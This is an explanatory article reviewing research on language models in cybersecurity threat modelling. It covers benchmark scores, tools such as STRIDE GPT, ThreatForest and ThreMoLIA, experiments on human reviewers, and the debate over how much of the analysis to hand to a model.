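General-purpose models already do very well on security quizzes. *Human Experts Can’t Beat Most LLMs at a Cybersecurity Knowledge Competition*, from the events company RSAC, describes a multiple-choice contest between attendees at its 2025 conference and 39 language models. The 279 people who took part got nearly 33% of their answers wrong. Only three models did worse, an early Llama model and two models with just half a billion parameters each. The models beat the humans on all 21 topics covered.

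The participants were volunteers who gave fewer than nine answers each on average, so the result is a rough guide to what professionals know. RSAC also reports that the models' accuracy drops substantially when they answer the same questions without a list of options.

Harder multiple-choice questions produce much lower scores. *CyberSOCEval* (Deason, Bali and colleagues, 2025) tests how well models interpret evidence that security analysts work with. It has 609 questions about logs of what malicious software did on a computer and 588 questions about 45 threat intelligence reports. A question can have several correct options, and a model gets credit only if it selects all of them and nothing else. Random guessing would score under 2% on either set.

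After correcting a bug in the malware test, Deason and colleagues reported that models scored 23–34% on the logs and 43–53% on the reports. Models scored 5 to 10 points higher on the reports when given the text instead of images of the pages. Models that reason before answering had no large advantage. The models tested included o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and newer models may well do better.

Chen and colleagues avoided multiple choice because analysts almost never pick an attacker from a list. In one task, models decided which of 488 articles deserved an analyst's attention. They found over 90% of the relevant articles, but at least 60% of the ones they accepted were irrelevant. Identifying attack techniques was harder, and no model exceeded 35% precision or 23% recall. The general-purpose models tested were GPT-4o and o3-mini, which are both old now.

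Newer models still raise too many false alarms in some security work. Anand, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations*, gave five frontier models computer logs from 51 scenarios, some with an attack and some without. Several models were good at spotting stolen data. In the other tasks, they often mistook harmless activity for an attack, apparently because of unusual file names or a lot of activity. Smaller models sometimes did as well as or better than larger ones.

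### A test of frontier models

The most recent results, from October 2026, come from a test introduced in *CTI-REALM* (2026). An agent reads a report about an attack, works out which techniques the attacker used, searches logs for traces of them, and writes a rule that an organisation could use to detect the attack. The final detection counts for 65% of the score. In *Unconstrained CTI-REALM with Open-Weights*, Garg, Gottumukkala and colleagues (2026) ran 26 general-purpose models on 50 of the test's tasks.

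Scores ranged from 0.27 to 0.74 out of 1. Claude Opus 5 got 0.69 and GPT-5.6-sol 0.68. Two models that anyone can download, GLM-5.3-flash and Kimi K3, got 0.74 and 0.72. Garg and colleagues treat the leading models as roughly tied, partly because another run of GLM-5.3-flash scored only 0.70. Costs differed far more, at $2 for the GLM run and $50 for Claude Opus 5.

They also found that a rule of the test had distorted earlier scores. The original version stops an agent after 70 messages and scores the whole task as zero, even if the agent has completed some of the steps. DeepSeek-v4-flash reached this limit on 12 of the 50 tasks. With a higher limit, its score rose from 0.51 to 0.62. A team comparing models on published scores could easily have concluded that a model was incapable when it only needed more messages.

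### From known attacks to an unfamiliar design

A model can interpret a report well and still do less well at the later steps. In the test by Garg and colleagues, Claude Opus 5 had the highest score for researching the threat, at 0.96, but its detection queries scored 0.50. Grok 4.6 had the highest-scoring queries, at 0.68, despite scoring 0.57 for the research. If skill at one step predicts so little about skill at another step in the same task, it is unlikely to predict much about skill at threat modelling, a different task.

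Threat modelling also starts from different material than most of these tests, which give the model a log or report of a past attack, or a question about a published fact. Someone modelling threats to the online shop has only its design. No catalogue records that this shop's checkout relies on a total calculated in the customer's browser, so the model would have to identify that from the design.

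The Carleton tests are closer to threat modelling because they use STRIDE, but they also don't test whether a model can find threats. A person had already found and written down each threat, so the models only had to label it. A model could label all six correctly and still miss the shop employee who issues refunds to a friend.

A team that has to keep its designs private is no longer limited to a small security-trained model. Qwen3.8-27B, a downloadable general-purpose model with 27 billion parameters, scored 0.68 in the October test, almost the same as Claude Opus 5. Deason and colleagues expect organisations will still want to build test sets from their own data. For threat modelling, a team could take a system it has already analysed, give each candidate model the design, and check which of the known threats the model finds.

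## Producing a threat model with a language model and reviewing it

After choosing a model, a team must decide what to tell it about the system, whether to ask for everything at once, and who will check the result. STRIDE GPT, a free tool, is a good place to start because it has grown from a simple form into a program that also reads code. SE Radio's *Matthew Adams on AI Threat Modeling and Stride GPT* (2024) identifies its author as Matthew Adams, head of security enablement at the bank Citi.

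### What to tell the model

In STRIDE GPT's simplest mode, the user enters a written description of the system and a few details, such as how people log in, whether the system faces the internet and whether it handles sensitive data. The tool puts these into a prepared prompt, sends it to a general-purpose model of the user's choice, and presents the answer as a list of STRIDE threats. The threats on the list come from the model rather than from a library of rules. Users can also have the model generate attack trees, fixes and test cases.

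A short description leaves a lot out. A three-sentence description of the online shop would probably mention logins, orders and card payments, but not refunds. To list the threat of an employee issuing refunds to a friend, the model would have to guess that this shop gives refunds, as most shops do. That guess would be right, but similar guesses would produce threats to parts the shop doesn't have.

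A diagram fills some of the gaps. STRIDE GPT users can upload a picture of one or draw it in the tool's editor. The tool extracts the components, connections and trust boundaries from an editor drawing as text, which according to its documentation gives the model much richer context than an image. Deason and colleagues similarly found that the models they tested understood threat reports better from text than from images of the pages. The tool can also draft a data flow diagram from the description. The user corrects the draft, and the tool includes the corrected version in later prompts as the definitive account of the system. Correcting a wrong arrow at this stage takes a minute and could prevent several wrong threats.

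Some tools use retrieval, in which software searches a collection of documents for relevant passages and adds them to the prompt. In early work from 2024, Elsharef, Zeng and Gu found that retrieval made a model's answers more concise and informative on both of their threat modelling tasks. Over 75% of the responses met human evaluators' expectations. Adamov and colleagues describe ThreMoLIA, a tool that combines retrieved threat frameworks with design documents, earlier threat models and a quality check.

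Code is the most detailed input, and using it avoids relying on the outdated design documents that the Dutch security teams described. But by the time a team has code, the design is harder to change. Code also rarely records what employees are supposed to do with the system, so the friend's refund may look normal in it.

### How STRIDE GPT reads code

Since version 0.16, STRIDE GPT has had a mode in which agents explore a codebase. A planning step divides the code into subsystems, such as logins and payments, and the user approves the plan. An agent then searches and reads each subsystem's files and reports threats. A final step looks for threats that involve several subsystems. A full run on a large codebase makes many requests and can be expensive, so users can use a stronger model for the planning and final steps and a cheaper one for the rest.

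The documentation includes a sample report on a fictional payments system, and two of the threats it lists could also arise in the online shop. In one, the system charges whatever amount the customer's device sends, without checking it against the order. In the other, the refund function checks that a user has logged in but not that the user is an administrator. The report gives the file and line numbers for both.

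Version 0.20 fixed several faults that could leave a run incomplete without anyone noticing. The planning step had relied on an alphabetical sample of the files, which one large directory could fill. On crAPI, a practice application from OWASP, the plan left out two of the six services, but the tool still reported the run as complete. A subsystem whose analysis had crashed looked the same as one in which the agent had found no threats. The report now marks subsystems that failed or that the agent never reached. A reviewer should therefore check what the tool examined before trusting a short list of threats.

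The same version checks the model's evidence. The agent has to quote the code behind each threat, and an ordinary program searches for the quotation in the file. If the program can't find it, the threat stays in the report with the label "unverified", so the reader can judge it. This catches invented code, but it doesn't show whether the quoted lines create a threat or whether code elsewhere already prevents it.

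A team that gives a model its code should also consider what else is in the folder. Some copies of a codebase contain access tokens in their version-control files, which STRIDE GPT now stops its agents from opening.

### ThreatForest's stages and checkpoints

Leo, Dykyi and colleagues (2026), in *THREATFOREST*, describe a more elaborate system that they built at Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud business. It also starts from code, but it produces attack trees and asks a person to check its work along the way. The main steps are:

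1. A scanner agent reads the code and summarises the system, including its technologies, login methods and data flows.
2. A person confirms or corrects the summary.
3. An interviewer agent asks the person how far along the project is, then asks follow-up questions and adds the answers to the summary.
4. Another agent writes the threats. Each one names an attacker, the access they have, what they can do and what harm follows.
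5. A person reviews the threats. They can remove or reorder threats directly, or comment on what is wrong or missing and have the agent try again.
6. For each threat, separate agents build an attack tree and propose fixes. In between, software matches each step of the tree to a technique in MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of what attackers are known to do.
7. Ordinary programs estimate how likely an attacker is to reach each point in the tree, then compile the report.

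Ordinary programs also check the agents' output at each stage. They check, for example, that every threat refers to a component in the summary and that every step in a tree has a valid parent. If a check fails, the agent tries again, up to a limit. These programs always give the same result for the same output and need almost no computing power, but they don't detect a false statement that is in the right format.

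Building the trees in parallel is faster, but it prevents the agents from sharing findings. If an attacker could use one stolen account both to copy data and to gain further privileges, ThreatForest analyses that account twice.

### How well ThreatForest did

Leo and colleagues ran ThreatForest on seven sample cloud applications, including a chatbot, a travel booking site and a healthcare analytics system. Its agents used Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from September 2025. ThreatForest listed 12 threats for every application, which suggests that the number depended more on the setup than on the applications. The attack trees had about 240 steps per application. ThreatForest was designed to produce one tree per threat, but it produced only 9 for the chatbot and 19 for a meeting transcription system.

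There was no answer key for these applications, so three language models with different instructions rated each item. A fourth model could lower their median score if it could point to a defect. "Excellent" counted as 1, "good" as 0.75, "acceptable" as 0.5, "poor" as 0.25 and "unacceptable" as 0. The threats averaged 0.63, the attack trees 0.64 and the fixes 0.68, all between acceptable and good. These averages measure rated quality, not the percentage of items that were correct, so they can't be compared with the precision or recall of other tools.

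The raters agreed closely, but they all ran on models from the family that had written the threats, so they could share its weaknesses. Leo and colleagues therefore had a model from a different family rescore 56 items. Its ratings were within one level of the panel's on 97.6% of the judgements that used the five-level scale, but they matched exactly only about half the time and tended to be more generous. Human experts were supposed to confirm the ratings, but the published scores are the panel's, so it is still unknown whether a security specialist would call these threats "good".

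Matching attack steps to the catalogue went much worse. The panel marked each match simply as right or wrong, and accepted only 29% of the 1,683 matches. To make a match, ThreatForest converts the attack step and each catalogue entry into a list of 768 numbers that represents its meaning. It then measures how closely the two lists point in the same direction:

similarity(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

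The software picks the entry with the highest similarity, provided it is at least 0.3. This threshold was so low that only one of 1,585 steps fell below it, not counting steps that only state a precondition. In one example, the software labelled the precondition that an insider has database permissions as "Serverless Execution", which is a way of running code. Some steps have no good match because the catalogue doesn't fully cover cloud services.

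A defender who looks up a wrongly matched technique will read about the wrong defences. The wrong matches seem to have affected ThreatForest's own fixes less. The agent that proposed the fixes scored 0.68 even though most of the matches it received were wrong, perhaps because it also had the attack tree and the summary of the system.

### The same job in a single request

To find out whether the stages were worth the trouble, Leo and colleagues also gave the whole job to one agent. It used the same model, could read the same files and had to produce the same kinds of output, but it wrote everything in one go, without the checking programs. It also named catalogue techniques from memory instead of using the similarity score. The same panel rated the results:

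| | ThreatForest | Single request |
|---|---|---|
| Threats | 0.63 | 0.71 |
| Attack trees | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| Matches to the catalogue | 0.29 | 0.63 |
| Fixes | 0.68 | 0.78 |
| Attack steps per application | 240 | 87 |
| Different techniques per application | 89 | about 29 |
| Cost per application | $7.78 | $1.33 |
| Time per application | 9.2 minutes | 6.9 minutes |

The single request did better on everything except the attack trees, at about a sixth of the cost. Its output also contained no invented technique numbers. However, Leo and colleagues warn that a panel from the same model family might favour its matches.

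ThreatForest produced nearly three times as many attack steps as the single request. Its trees were also similar in depth from one application to the next, while the average depth of the single request's trees ranged from 2.0 to 6.6. Consistent depth makes it easier to review many trees.

The lead in coverage is smaller than it looks, though. If the panel accepted 29% of ThreatForest's matches, about 70 per application were right, compared with about 55 for the single request (63% of 87 steps, assuming that it matched every step). The count of 89 techniques also includes the wrong matches. ThreatForest wrote more about each application, but nobody compared either output with a list of known threats, so the extra steps don't show that it found more of the real ones.

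ThreatForest's other advantage is that people can correct it partway through. This could matter more than anything in the table, since one wrong fact in the summary can affect everything after it. But Leo and colleagues didn't measure how much the human checkpoints improved the output, or try a compromise where a person corrects the summary and a single request does the rest.

### Facts that the model made up

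The most common defect in ThreatForest's threats was a reference to a component missing from the system summary. This helped lower their technical accuracy score to 0.59, while their relevance scored 0.72. One of the checking programs was supposed to reject such threats, but it may have checked only the list of affected components and not the description the model wrote. Some of these references may also have been correct, if the scanner missed a real component. Leo and colleagues didn't measure how often the model invented a component.

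In her master's thesis, *Applicability and Validity of AI-Driven Threat Modelling Tools*, Bakka (2025) found the same problem in other tools, some of which listed assets that the real system did not have. She concluded that such tools were useful as aids but not yet suitable for use on their own.

For the online shop, a model might write that an attacker could steal card numbers from the order store. The order store exists, but it holds no card numbers because the outside payment company handles the cards. A developer who knows the shop would notice this immediately, but a security specialist from another department might find the threat plausible and ask the team to encrypt data that it doesn't hold.

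An invented defence would be harder to notice. If the model assumes that the shop limits login attempts, it may leave password guessing off the list, and nothing in the report would look wrong. A reviewer can check every component and piece of data on the list against the diagram, but to find a missing threat they have to think about the system for themselves.

*AI And the TMM*, a set of conference slides, calls invented threats a "silent failure" because they look just like real ones. It also lists overtrust as a silent failure, and compares uncritically accepting a language model's threat model to a crash that happens six months later, when someone breaks in.

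### Do diagrams and a second opinion help reviewers?

A reviewer who doubts a threat could look at the diagram again or ask a language model. Mbaka and her colleagues have run several experiments on whether either helps.

*Usefulness of data flow diagrams and large language models* (Mbaka and Tuma, 2024) reports a pilot with 41 master's students. Each student read about two common tasks, updating code on GitHub and deploying software on Kubernetes, a system for running applications across many computers. For each task, they had to pick out the real threats from a list of five real ones and five invented by the researchers. Some students also got a data flow diagram, some had to consult GPT-3.5, some had both and some had neither.

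One of the made-up threats was that an outsider without any privileges could submit code to the GitHub repository. The researchers considered it false because GitHub lets owners set rules that would block this. Everything the threat mentions is real, so checking it against a diagram wouldn't expose the error. A reviewer would have to know how GitHub's protections work and, strictly speaking, whether the owner has turned them on.

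The first two columns of numbers below are the averages Mbaka and Tuma report for the two tasks together. The last column adds the real threats students accepted to the made-up ones they rejected. A student who accepted every threat would score 10.

| Help available | Real threats accepted (of 10) | Made-up threats accepted (of 10) | Correct judgements (of 20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 7.4 | 3.1 | 14.3 |
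| Diagram | 6.0 | 3.5 | 12.5 |
| Language model | 9.4 | 4.7 | 14.7 |
| Both | 8.1 | 7.4 | 10.7 |

Students who consulted the model accepted more threats of both kinds. For students who had only the model, the gains and losses nearly cancelled out. Students who had both the model and the diagram did worst, only slightly better than if they had accepted every threat.

All 21 students with access to the model accepted its first answer, and only two had any hands-on security experience. GPT-3.5 is an old model, and a current one would probably give better advice. The groups had only about ten students each, so the differences between them could easily be due to chance.

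Mbaka (2025) summarised the final, more ambitious experiment in a talk, *Security Threat Analysis and Risk Assessment*, without giving figures. People with some extra material judged threats no better than people with none, and adding more material did not help either. Results were equivalent for diagrams and language models. The study therefore did not confirm the pilot's most alarming result, that combining the two did serious damage, and it found no benefit from the model's advice.

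A separate experiment on diagrams had a similar result. In *Assessing the usefulness of Data Flow Diagrams for validating security threats*, Mbaka, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave 98 students in two countries a mixture of real and fabricated threats. Some students had a data flow diagram in addition to a sequence diagram, which shows the order in which parts of a system exchange messages. The data flow diagram had no significant effect on how well they judged the threats, although students considered it more useful when they also had a sequence diagram. In *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems*, Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues (2026) summarise the study as showing that written descriptions of the case and the threats are sometimes more useful than diagrams.

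Diagrams can still be useful. The students judged threats that someone else had listed, and a diagram may help more with thinking of threats. It also helps a reviewer catch components that don't exist, though these experiments didn't set out to test that. But giving reviewers a diagram, or having them ask a second model about each entry, probably won't make a bad list safe.

### What makes a threat description useful

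The way a tool words its threats matters if reviewers depend mostly on the text. In *On the usefulness of LLM-generated threat descriptions*, a workshop talk, Verreydt, Van Landuyt and colleagues point out that most evaluations measure precision and recall but not whether anyone could use the output. They propose that a useful description is actionable (it identifies the design flaw and suggests a fix), motivated (it explains how likely and how harmful the threat is) and instantiated (it fits the particular system).

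Their examples come from a system that recognises users' faces. Applying STRIDE to a diagram by hand gives entries such as "User can be spoofed". A language model's output instead described an attacker who holds up a good photograph or video of the user. ChatGPT's output described malware that steals the stored measurements of a user's face, and recommended encrypting them in a protected part of the device. STRIDE GPT's output explained that an attacker might use such stolen measurements to identify the person or to train a system that imitates them.

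Both tools also repeated common security advice without adapting it to the system. ChatGPT warned that attackers might try one set of face measurements after another, and recommended locking them out after repeated failures, as with passwords. STRIDE GPT's list of threats included logging every login attempt, which is a defence.

The examples illustrate the three qualities but don't show how often a model achieves them. Verreydt and colleagues leave it to future work to find out what users consider useful and which prompts produce it. A threat can also have all three qualities without being real. For example, a model could give a precise location, a convincing account of the harm and a sensible fix for the theft of card numbers that the shop doesn't have.

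### Too much to read

Long output makes the review harder. *Lessons from Threat Modeling Intensive With AI*, on the Shostack + Friends Blog, describes a course in which Shostack, who has taught threat modelling for years, let participants use chatbots. Some got more than 50 pages of output, which nobody wanted to review. One gave ChatGPT the same prompt three times and got 20 threats in one run and 44 in another. A rule-based tool would have returned the same list each time. Participants got shorter and better output, with fewer "imaginary risk tables", when they asked for bullet points or included examples of what they wanted.

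*LLM Threat Modeling Is Fun*, on the Shostack + Friends Blog, recounts that no one wanted to stop producing and start evaluating, partly because they enjoyed the work and partly because it was always easier to ask the chatbot another question. A team could deal with this by deciding before it starts how many threats it has time to check, and by having someone who didn't write the prompts check them.

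Shostack thinks reviewers also need some skill in threat modelling. Some participants who did read the output told him that before the course they would have accepted it as a good threat model. In *Claude Opus 4.7 and Threat Modeling*, on the Shostack + Friends Blog, he examines Claude's answer about the security of a short program. Its list of "assets at risk" mixed things an attacker might want, such as a user database, with ways of attacking, such as unsafe handling of incoming data. He calls the answer a bad threat model that is just credible enough to convince a non-expert.

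That seems a little harsh. The answer also listed five concrete problems in the code, including passwords stored as plain text, that a developer could have started fixing right away. Part of his objection, that it began with assets and attackers instead of the four questions, is a disagreement about method. But his main complaint holds, because a muddled list makes it hard to tell what is missing, and a reader who has never made a threat model may not notice that it is muddled.

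### What a team loses when it doesn't do the thinking

In *How could LLMs change threat modeling*, on the Shostack + Friends Blog, Shostack argues that much of the work goes into writing records, while much of the value comes from people taking part. A team that discusses its design may move a trust boundary or drop a bad idea, and little of this appears in the final document. On this view, a language model that produces more documents would automate the less valuable part, so even a perfect list of threats might not satisfy him. When he joined Microsoft, the process had 17 steps, and the first was to list all of one's assumptions, which no one ever used. He cut the process to five steps and later to four.

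Equinor, a Norwegian energy company, has turned a similar view into a rule. Its *AI-Assisted Threat Modeling* tells teams not to generate threat models with AI, because the value comes from thinking through the system together. It tells them to make their own threat model first, then use AI to challenge it, discuss attacks and fixes, or explain unfamiliar ideas. A team that already has its own list of threats can also compare it with the language model's, and is less likely to accept the first answer the way the students did.

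The opposite view is that people gain little from working through STRIDE by hand. The Security Table (2024), a podcast, discussed a blog post whose author called STRIDE an old, slow and mechanical checklist and proposed having language models do it instead of people. One of the hosts found it odd to list STRIDE's faults and then hand it to a model. Still, the work is repetitive, and Scandariato's students missed about two thirds of the threats. A team could let a model do the repetitive work and still hold the discussion themselves.

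AppSecGuy's *Threat modeling in the age of AI* (2026) recommends holding a workshop before using the model for the analysis, because workshops are where people mention the strange things their system does in practice. Izar Tarandach, whom Shostack quotes, prefers a conversation in which the model acts like a friend who asks awkward questions, and warns against letting it file threats "on autopilot". The German consultancy inovex built a chatbot that interviews the team, and reports from its own projects that this improved people's understanding as well as their lists of threats. If so, using a model doesn't have to mean less thinking, but the evidence is weak because inovex is describing its own product.

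Without a language model, a system often gets no threat model. In *Mansplaining your threat model, as a service*, on the Shostack + Friends Blog, Shostack accepts that a language model might improve security compared with doing nothing or leaving the job to untrained people. For a system at the bottom of a backlog, like those in the Dutch organisations, a flawed list of threats that a developer spends half an hour reading may well be an improvement. The case for getting the team together is much stronger for a payment system.

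Shostack sells training in threat modelling and sits on the advisory board of IriusRisk, which sells AI tools for it, so he has commercial interests on both sides. Neither he nor his critics have measured what teams learn. The best evidence for his view is indirect: the Dutch participants valued the process above the document, and Scandariato's third-year students wrote better security requirements after using STRIDE. An experiment could have some teams make a threat model and others review one made by a language model, then compare how well the teams handle a later change to the design.

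His argument also holds for better models. He was sceptical that chatbots would soon produce decent threat models, and better models may prove him wrong, but a team can have an excellent list of threats and still not understand its own system. His colleague Dandy adds in *Why threat modeling is the technique that survives AI disruption* that this problem grows as language models write more of the code. A developer who wrote the shop's checkout would probably remember that it relies on a total from the customer's browser. If one model wrote the checkout and another wrote the threat model, the reviewer may be the first person to think about where that total comes from.

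## Language models against specialist tools and experts on the same system

Few researchers have compared the threats that a language model and a specialist tool or expert find in the same system. The two most useful comparisons seem to conflict. In one, a tool built on GPT-5 covered more known vulnerabilities than Microsoft Threat Modeling Tool. In the other, six tools built on language models did poorly against lists written by people, especially on the threats that experts had found. Both results can be right, because a language model may find more standard threats than a rule-based tool and still miss threats that a specialist would notice in a particular system.

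### How ThreMoLIA works

In the first comparison, Adamov and colleagues tested ThreMoLIA, a tool developed by their own team, on AzureGoat and VulnBank, the two applications built with deliberate vulnerabilities. Jedrzejewski, Fucci and Adamov (2025) had set out the tool's design about a year earlier in *ThreMoLIA*. They wanted a tool for applications that contain a language model, such as a customer support chatbot, because existing threat modelling tools didn't cover the threats specific to those applications.

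The tool retrieves relevant passages from the system's documents, threat frameworks and earlier threat models, and adds them to a prompt that contains the data flow diagram. The language model then writes the threats, and a final step checks them.

The original plan for that final step included metamorphic tests, in which software changes the input and checks that the output changes as expected. For example, if the software deletes the payment company from the online shop's diagram, the threats to it should disappear. These tests can check a threat model without an answer key, but an incomplete list of threats can still pass.

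The choice of frameworks affects the results. ThreMoLIA can draw on STRIDE, the OWASP Top 10 (a list of common web security risks) and MITRE ATT&CK, as well as three collections of threats to AI systems. Microsoft's tool has only its library of STRIDE rules.

### Seven flaws in a cloud system and 63 in a bank

ThreMoLIA and Microsoft's tool received the same diagrams and description of each application, and neither had access to the list of known vulnerabilities. Microsoft's tool ran once per application. ThreMoLIA ran three times in each configuration, and the researchers scored the aggregated results.

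The researchers ran ThreMoLIA on VulnBank with the diagram alone, then with one addition from the project's documentation, and then with two. They call these runs zero-shot, one-shot and two-shot, although "shot" usually refers to a worked example. They also merged the threats from the one-shot and two-shot runs.

| Application | Tool and input | Known vulnerabilities covered | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
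| AzureGoat | ThreMoLIA, no added documentation | 7 of 7 | 100% |
| AzureGoat | Microsoft's tool | 4 of 7 | 57% |
| VulnBank | ThreMoLIA, diagram only | 46 of 63 | 73% |
| VulnBank | ThreMoLIA, one addition | 54 of 63 | 86% |
| VulnBank | ThreMoLIA, two additions | 52 of 63 | 83% |
| VulnBank | ThreMoLIA, last two merged | 58 of 63 | 92% |
| VulnBank | Microsoft's tool | 35 of 63 | 56% |

On AzureGoat, Microsoft's tool missed cross-site scripting, server-side request forgery (which lets an attacker make the server send requests on the attacker's behalf) and an insecure direct object reference. The shop's order page has this last kind of flaw, because it never checks whose order it is displaying.

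The tool missed cross-site scripting on AzureGoat, even though its default library has a rule for it. On VulnBank, it covered every client-side flaw, a category that usually includes cross-site scripting. The shapes or properties in the AzureGoat diagram may not have triggered the rule. If so, someone who drew the diagram differently might have got a better score from the same tool.

AzureGoat is also too small to prove much. The tools differed on three vulnerabilities, and ThreMoLIA covered all three. If a coin flip had decided which tool covered each one, one tool or the other would have covered all three a quarter of the time.

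VulnBank provides better evidence. Its fairest comparison is 46 against 35, because both tools worked from the diagram. The higher ThreMoLIA scores depended on extra documentation, which Microsoft's tool can't read. Being able to use documents is a real advantage of language models, but it is different from finding more in the same diagram.

More documentation didn't always help. If the merged list simply combines the two others, the number of vulnerabilities that both configurations covered is:

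54 + 52 − 58 = 48

With the second addition, the tool found four more vulnerabilities but missed six it had found before. Jedrzejewski and colleagues had warned that important details might get lost if the tool retrieved too much material, which could have happened here. Random variation between runs could also explain a difference this small.

### The comparison without the chatbot

VulnBank includes an AI customer support chatbot, which accounts for 10 of the 63 known vulnerabilities. Microsoft's tool missed all ten, while ThreMoLIA's best configurations covered them all. The difference matters to teams whose product includes a chatbot, but it mostly reflects which threats each tool's creators had put in its reference material. A user could add rules about chatbots to Microsoft's tool.

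Without the chatbot, 53 vulnerabilities remain. Microsoft's tool still covered 35 of them, or 66%. The merged ThreMoLIA list covered 48, or 91%. For the other configurations, subtracting all ten chatbot flaws gives the lowest possible score:

| Tool and input | Covered, of 63 | Covered without the chatbot, of 53 |
|---|---|---|
| ThreMoLIA, diagram only | 46 | at least 36 (68%) |
| ThreMoLIA, one addition | 54 | at least 44 (83%) |
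| ThreMoLIA, two additions | 52 | at least 42 (79%) |
| ThreMoLIA, last two merged | 58 | 48 (91%) |
| Microsoft's tool | 35 | 35 (66%) |

The diagram-only row has the widest range. On the rest of the bank, that configuration covered one more vulnerability than Microsoft's tool if it covered all ten chatbot flaws, and 11 more if it covered none of them. With documentation, ThreMoLIA was ahead by at least seven, however many of the chatbot flaws it covered.

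The best configurations also covered all nine flaws in authentication and authorisation. Microsoft's tool did best on conventional problems, fully covering session management (how a site keeps track of who is logged in) and client-side flaws. The five vulnerabilities missing from the merged ThreMoLIA list were all outside the chatbot, so a team that ran both tools might have covered some of them.

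### What the coverage scores leave out

The coverage score ignores false alarms, and Adamov and colleagues leave measuring precision and analysts' time to future work. In ThreMoLIA, before anyone scores the list, a language model removes threats it judges to be invented. The researchers treat the remaining threats as valid if they match a framework such as STRIDE. But a threat can match STRIDE without applying to the system. The theft of card numbers from a shop that doesn't store them would still count as information disclosure.

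This scoring also favours longer lists, including those made by merging two lists. The expert who marked the lists had to decide which broadly worded threats were specific enough to count. The study doesn't mention hiding which tool produced each list, so the expert could have been more generous to one tool without meaning to.

The researchers also knew their own tool well and may have had less practice with Microsoft's. GPT-5 may have drawn on training data about the two public applications.

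The experiment also can't show how much of the result came from GPT-5 itself, because it never tested GPT-5 on the diagram without the retrieved frameworks. Adding components to a model doesn't always help, as Amazon's researchers found with ThreatForest. A team without ThreMoLIA might get similar coverage by giving a current model the diagram and a list of frameworks, but this experiment didn't test that.

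Still, GPT-5 with some documentation probably covers more of the standard web flaws than Microsoft's tool. A few generous marking decisions would be unlikely to explain a lead of 13 out of 53. The size of the lead is much less certain, and it is unknown how many wrong entries someone would have to read to get the extra coverage.

### Six tools against human threat modellers

Mollaeefar and colleagues compared language models with people rather than a rule-based tool. They used two systems with biometric authentication, which verifies users by a physical feature such as a face or fingerprint. Their four baselines represented the threats that novice and expert threat modellers find. Six tools generated 56 threat models, and software compared these with the baselines.

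The generated threats somewhat resembled the human ones, but the tools performed poorly, particularly at finding expert-level threats. This is a serious problem for a team that wants to replace its specialist, because a specialist's main contribution is finding threats that other people would miss.

This is probably because standard threats appear in thousands of documents, while a threat that an expert finds may depend on an unusual feature of one system. For example, users can change a stolen password but can't change their face if their face data is stolen, so someone who understands this will ask what happens to users after a theft. In the workshop talk by Verreydt and colleagues, ChatGPT's advice for a face recognition system was about password guessing, and could have applied to almost any login page.

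The benchmark also compared prompts that included several worked examples, gave the model security knowledge first, or told it to play a role, such as a security expert. The choice of prompt explained about as much of the difference between tools as the underlying model's reasoning ability did. A team that buys a tool for its underlying model may therefore be disappointed, and a better prompt could make up for some of a model's weaknesses.

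### A hundred cloud designs

*ACSE-Eval* (Munshi, Pathak and colleagues, 2025) is a larger test that also uses experts' threat models as the answer key. It covers 100 systems that run on Amazon's cloud, from simple web applications to services spread over several regions. An agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet helped design each system, a software engineer reviewed the design, and two security engineers worked out the threats together. The team also deployed the systems to check that they worked. Experts spent over 2,500 hours on the dataset, about 25 per system.

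The models received infrastructure code, which specifies the cloud components to set up and how to configure them. This makes the task easier than working from a design alone, because the code may show, for example, that a storage area is unencrypted. In half of the configurations, the models also received the code that draws the architecture diagram.

Munshi and colleagues calculated recall separately for three frameworks. The table gives the averages with the diagram code and no worked examples:

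| Model | STRIDE | OWASP Top 10 | MITRE ATT&CK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 98.4% | 89.1% | 46.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 97.4% | 88.1% | 42.8% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 94.8% | 68.4% | 38.5% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 84.7% | 70.2% | 38.9% |
| GPT-4o | 66.3% | 41.6% | 19.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 57.6% | 40.5% | 19.3% |

On the same 100 systems, Gemini 2.5 Pro looks nearly perfect in the first column but misses more than half in the last. Much of the gap probably comes from the number of labels. STRIDE has six categories, so a model that writes at least one threat for each can hardly miss any. The OWASP list has ten, and ATT&CK has hundreds of techniques, many of them so similar that a model can describe an attack well but attach the wrong one. Choosing the right STRIDE categories is therefore weak evidence of finding the right threats, as it was in Carleton University's 5G sorting tests.

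The framework can also change which model appears better. DeepSeek V3 scored ten points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet on STRIDE but slightly lower on the other two frameworks.

Worked examples helped some models and hurt others. With three examples in the prompt, GPT-4.1 scored 98.7% on STRIDE, 90.0% on the OWASP list and 49.9% on ATT&CK, the best scores in the study. GPT-4o's STRIDE score rose from 66% to 84%, but Gemini's fell from 98% to 93% and Claude 3.5 Haiku's fell from 58% to 20%. The diagram code had smaller and less consistent effects. Without examples, it raised GPT-4.1's OWASP score by about six points and lowered its ATT&CK score by about one and a half.

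The test did not include a rule-based tool. A tool with at least one rule per STRIDE category might well have scored highly on STRIDE too, so the high numbers in the first column don't show that a language model is necessary. The test also can't show that a model does better than the experts, because the experts' lists define a perfect score.

### Deciding whether two threats are the same

Every one of these tests needs some way of deciding whether a generated threat matches an item on the answer list. The simplest automatic method is to compare the words. Munshi and colleagues used a measure called ROUGE-L alongside their recall scores. It finds the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order, allowing gaps. With equal weight on both texts, it works like F1:

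R = shared words / words in the expert's text

P = shared words / words in the model's text

ROUGE-L = 2 × R × P / (R + P)

Suppose the expert's list for the online shop contains "A customer reads other customers' orders". One tool writes "A customer alters other customers' orders", and another writes "Someone views purchases belonging to another user". The first sentence shares five of its six words with the expert's:

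ROUGE-L = 2 × (5/6) × (5/6) / (5/6 + 5/6) ≈ 83%

The second scores zero because it shares no words with the expert's wording, even though it describes the same threat. The first describes a different threat (tampering instead of information disclosure).

Mollaeefar and colleagues compared the meanings of threats using sentence transformers, which are small language models, much as ThreatForest compared attack steps with catalogue entries. This method handles synonyms much better, so "views purchases" should come out close to "reads orders". It can still confuse threats that share a topic. Two sentences about customers and orders may be rated as similar even if one says "reads" and the other says "alters", a difference that matters a lot to the shop.

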